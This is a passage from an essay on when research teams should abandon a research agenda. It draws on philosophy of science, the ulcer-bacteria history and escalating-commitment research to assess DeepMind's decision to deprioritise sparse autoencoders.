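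They do agree with Zollman that it helps if a field keeps trying different methods for a while. In a later review, Zollman (2025, *Beliefs and Social Networks*) accepts that this matters mainly for hard problems, and adds that exploration is a public good. Whoever tries the less promising method gives up a better expected result, but everyone learns from what they find, so too few people try it.

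The ulcer case doesn't support secrecy either. According to Radomski and colleagues, the bacterial hypothesis was already in decline before Palmer's negative result. Šešelja and Straßer think information flowed too poorly rather than too freely, and the neglected advice about silver stains fits their view. A safety team should therefore publish a negative result, and worry instead about whether anyone will keep testing the method.

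The model also keeps B's success rate fixed, which is an important limitation for SAEs because real methods can improve as people work on them, as neural networks did. If everyone leaves, the method stops improving, and its old results keep looking like good reasons to stay away.

### Staying too long

Most new methods fail their first tests, so a team that left after every failure would rarely finish anything. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain when it is reasonable to persist. In his account, a research programme has a core that its supporters keep and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they may change. In the ulcer case, the core was the claim that bacteria cause the disease. The assumption that Palmer's stain would reveal the bacteria was part of the belt, so supporters could drop it and keep the core.

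Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain away each failure after it happens. Blaming the stain was progressive because it implied that a silver stain would show the bacteria. DeepMind's team made a similar move when it suspected that the wrong training data had spoiled its sparse probes. If so, SAEs trained on chat data would do better. They did, but they closed only about half the gap.

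The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the distinction sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for another year. But any fixed deadline would be arbitrary and would have ended some programmes that later succeeded. Lakatos largely accepted this and replied that it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters were honest about the risk and about how the rival programmes were doing.

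Feyerabend's objection is a good argument against any rule for declaring an idea dead. It is less of a problem for a team, which only has to decide how many people should work on the idea next year. The team can keep some people on it and change the number later.

The psychologist Barry Staw showed why people who start a project may be bad at deciding whether to leave it. In an experiment published in 1976, business students played an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told all the students how that division had done and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

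In Staw's classroom game, students who had made the first funding choice gave the failing division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Both groups had the same information, so the difference didn't come from better reasons to believe in the division. Staw attributed it to people's desire to justify their earlier decision, an effect known as escalating commitment. A classroom game is only rough evidence about research teams, which know far more about their projects and have careers at stake. Still, Turner's account of ending the Gemini steering project suggests that research teams face the same pressure.

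### Six questions for a team

These cases suggest six questions to ask before leaving an agenda:

| Question | Leaving looks justified if | Leaving looks premature if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team say in advance how the agenda could fail? | It named a result that would change its mind, and then got that result | It decided what the result meant only afterwards |
| Did it try the strongest version? | The best available version failed in a test that could have shown success | Only an early or simple version failed, such as a one-layer network |
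| Do independent tests agree? | Groups with different tools and tasks reach the same answer | The tests share something that could be at fault, such as one stain |
| Is progress on known defects slowing? | Each fix brings less, or makes another defect worse | Recent fixes still bring large gains |
| Does anyone else carry on? | Other groups have the people and tools to continue | Hardly anyone would be left |
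| Are the conditions for return written down? | The team has named a measurable result and a date for checking | It will return "if things change" |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because if a test could not have detected success, it doesn't matter how many people repeated it or how clearly they had predicted failure. The questions about continuing work and conditions for return limit the damage if a team misjudges whether the agenda will succeed, but unlike the other questions, they don't help the team make that judgment.

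Slowing progress is the easiest sign to misread, because a defect can go on shrinking without ever becoming small enough. Suppose a team measures an error of 40, then 30 a year later, then 28. The improvement fell from 10 to 2, a factor of five. If it keeps falling at that rate, all future improvements add up to

$$0.4 + 0.08 + 0.016 + \dots = 0.5$$

so the error will level off at about 27.5. If the method becomes useful only at 10, the team needs a new idea and not just more time. If the error had gone from 40 to 20 to 10, the same calculation would be a reason to stay. Three measurements are very few, though, and a single new idea can break the pattern, as backpropagation did.

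### Two weeks and one extension

Google DeepMind's interpretability team avoids drifting by setting a two-week deadline before starting an exploratory project and dropping the direction if it shows no promise by then. Every few days, researchers also ask whether they have found anything interesting or are stuck on an unproductive tangent.

At the deadline, researchers try to show that their findings help with a measurable task, which may be one they hadn't thought of at the start. The team recommends talking to someone outside the project, who has less to justify, as Staw's experiment suggests. Researchers who can't find a task their findings help with but want to continue may set one more deadline.

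How well this works depends on how quickly a good direction shows that it is good. Suppose bad directions never show a promising sign, and good ones show their first sign after an average wait of T weeks, with the same chance in every week. The probability that a good direction has shown nothing after t weeks is e^(−t/T). If half of all directions are good, the chance that a silent one is good is

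$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{e^{-t/T}}{1 + e^{-t/T}}$$

With invented waiting times, a two-week check and one equally long extension give:

| Average wait for a first sign | Good directions that show a sign within 2 weeks | Within 4 weeks | Chance that a direction silent for 4 weeks is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 86% | 98% | 2% |
| 4 weeks | 39% | 63% | 27% |
| 26 weeks | 7% | 14% | 46% |

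When experiments are quick, the extension catches nearly everything the first check missed. When a first sign usually takes half a year, four weeks without one lower the chance that a direction is good only from 50% to 46%, yet the rule would end 86% of the good directions. For example, in the ulcer research, the laboratory in Perth at first threw away its cultures after two days if nothing had grown. It obtained the first colonies of *Helicobacter* in 1982, when the plates stayed in the incubator over the long Easter weekend.

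DeepMind's team recognises the problem and says that work with slower feedback, such as developing new network architectures, needs longer periods. It also treats the deadline as a decision point, where researchers who still have ideas or see progress may choose to continue. The two-week deadline applies to a single approach, not a whole agenda. A team can try another approach to the same problem when the first one fails, and only a run of such failures is much evidence against the agenda. The remaining danger is that a team that sets the same short deadline for everything will gradually end up with mostly fast projects, whether or not those matter most.

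### How the SAE decision does

DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs passes the test of prediction. Smith and colleagues had predicted that sparse probes would generalise better, and the data showed otherwise. Outsiders know of the prediction only from the team's own account, published with the results, but people seldom invent a prediction that turned out wrong. The team apparently didn't decide beforehand how much effort it would move to other work if the prediction failed.

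The move away from SAEs also passes the test of whether others continued the work. Anthropic and many academic groups were still working on SAEs, and Gemma Scope 2 later gave them new tools. In the ulcer case, by contrast, almost nobody was left to notice a mistake.

Independent tests supported the decision for tasks where researchers had named the concept in advance. Many of the negative results relied on Gemma Scope, much as Palmer's many biopsies all relied on one stain, but the main probing result also held with other SAEs. In March 2025, there were hardly any comparable tests of whether SAEs could discover something unexpected. The team kept SAEs for that purpose, so the evidence mostly supported its change of staffing. Its remark that SAEs would plausibly never be a game-changer went further than the evidence.

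The decision fails the criterion of trying the method's strongest version. The team retrained its SAEs, which is more than most critics of a method would do, but it didn't test a Matryoshka SAE, even though it had named that design as a reason for optimism. This is uncomfortably similar to what Palmer did, citing the paper on silver stains but using a different stain. The consequences were probably smaller here, because even an excellent SAE could only have matched the linear probe. Matching it would have justified keeping a few more people on SAEs, but hardly most of the team.

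Nobody can say whether progress on the known defects was slowing, because researchers had no comparable measurements over several years. Matryoshka SAEs had just sharply reduced feature absorption, but reconstruction error remained hard to reduce.

The conditions for return are the clearest failure and the easiest to fix. The team's two conditions, an important and tractable direction or significant progress on the core problems, were so loose that people could disagree about whether almost any later result met them. The team might more usefully have said it would reconsider if a probe with 20 latents came within 0.005 of the linear probe's AUROC on the unfamiliar prompts, or if investigators with an SAE clearly beat investigators without one in a blind auditing game. It could also have committed to having someone check every six months.

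Escalating commitment probably didn't distort the decision to leave. Tom Lieberum, the first author of the Gemma Scope paper, co-wrote the March post with several others who had built the tools they were setting aside. If they had been trying to justify their earlier work, they would have stayed. But a public exit is also a commitment, because people who have announced that a field over-invested in a method have some reason to overlook its later successes. Somebody who didn't sign the announcement should therefore judge whether the conditions for return have been met.

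Together, the failures don't make the exit premature. The missing Matryoshka test would have taken little effort, but its result could hardly have justified keeping most of the team on SAEs. Better conditions for returning to SAEs would have changed only what happened after the team left.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Whether an exit was justified depends on what the team knew when it decided to leave. In later tests, SAEs did little to help discover hidden behaviours, which makes the decision look better, but the team didn't have those results in March 2025 and deserves no credit for them. Likewise, if someone found a way to fix SAEs next year, that wouldn't show that the team had reasoned badly. A team that gives an agenda a 15% chance of a breakthrough and leaves for something better should expect to miss a breakthrough about one time in seven.

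A single outcome therefore reveals little about how well a team decides. Suppose careful teams make the right choice 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. If a team had even odds of being careful, one choice that turns out well raises the probability only to 57%:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

With 16 good outcomes in 20 decisions, it rises to about 86%. No team leaves 20 large agendas, but a team that reviews its projects every few weeks makes 20 smaller decisions in a year or two. To learn from them, it has to write down its reasons and its estimate when it makes each decision, because knowing the result could change how it remembers them.

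Such a record still has a gap. A team usually finds out when it kept a bad project, because the project keeps failing, but it rarely finds out when it dropped a good one. It could fill the gap by picking a few dropped projects at random and giving each another month. If it had dropped 40 projects and one of four revived ones succeeded, the best estimate would be that about ten of the 40 had deserved more time. Four is a very small sample, so the true number could easily be three or twenty, but without reviving any projects the team would have no estimate.
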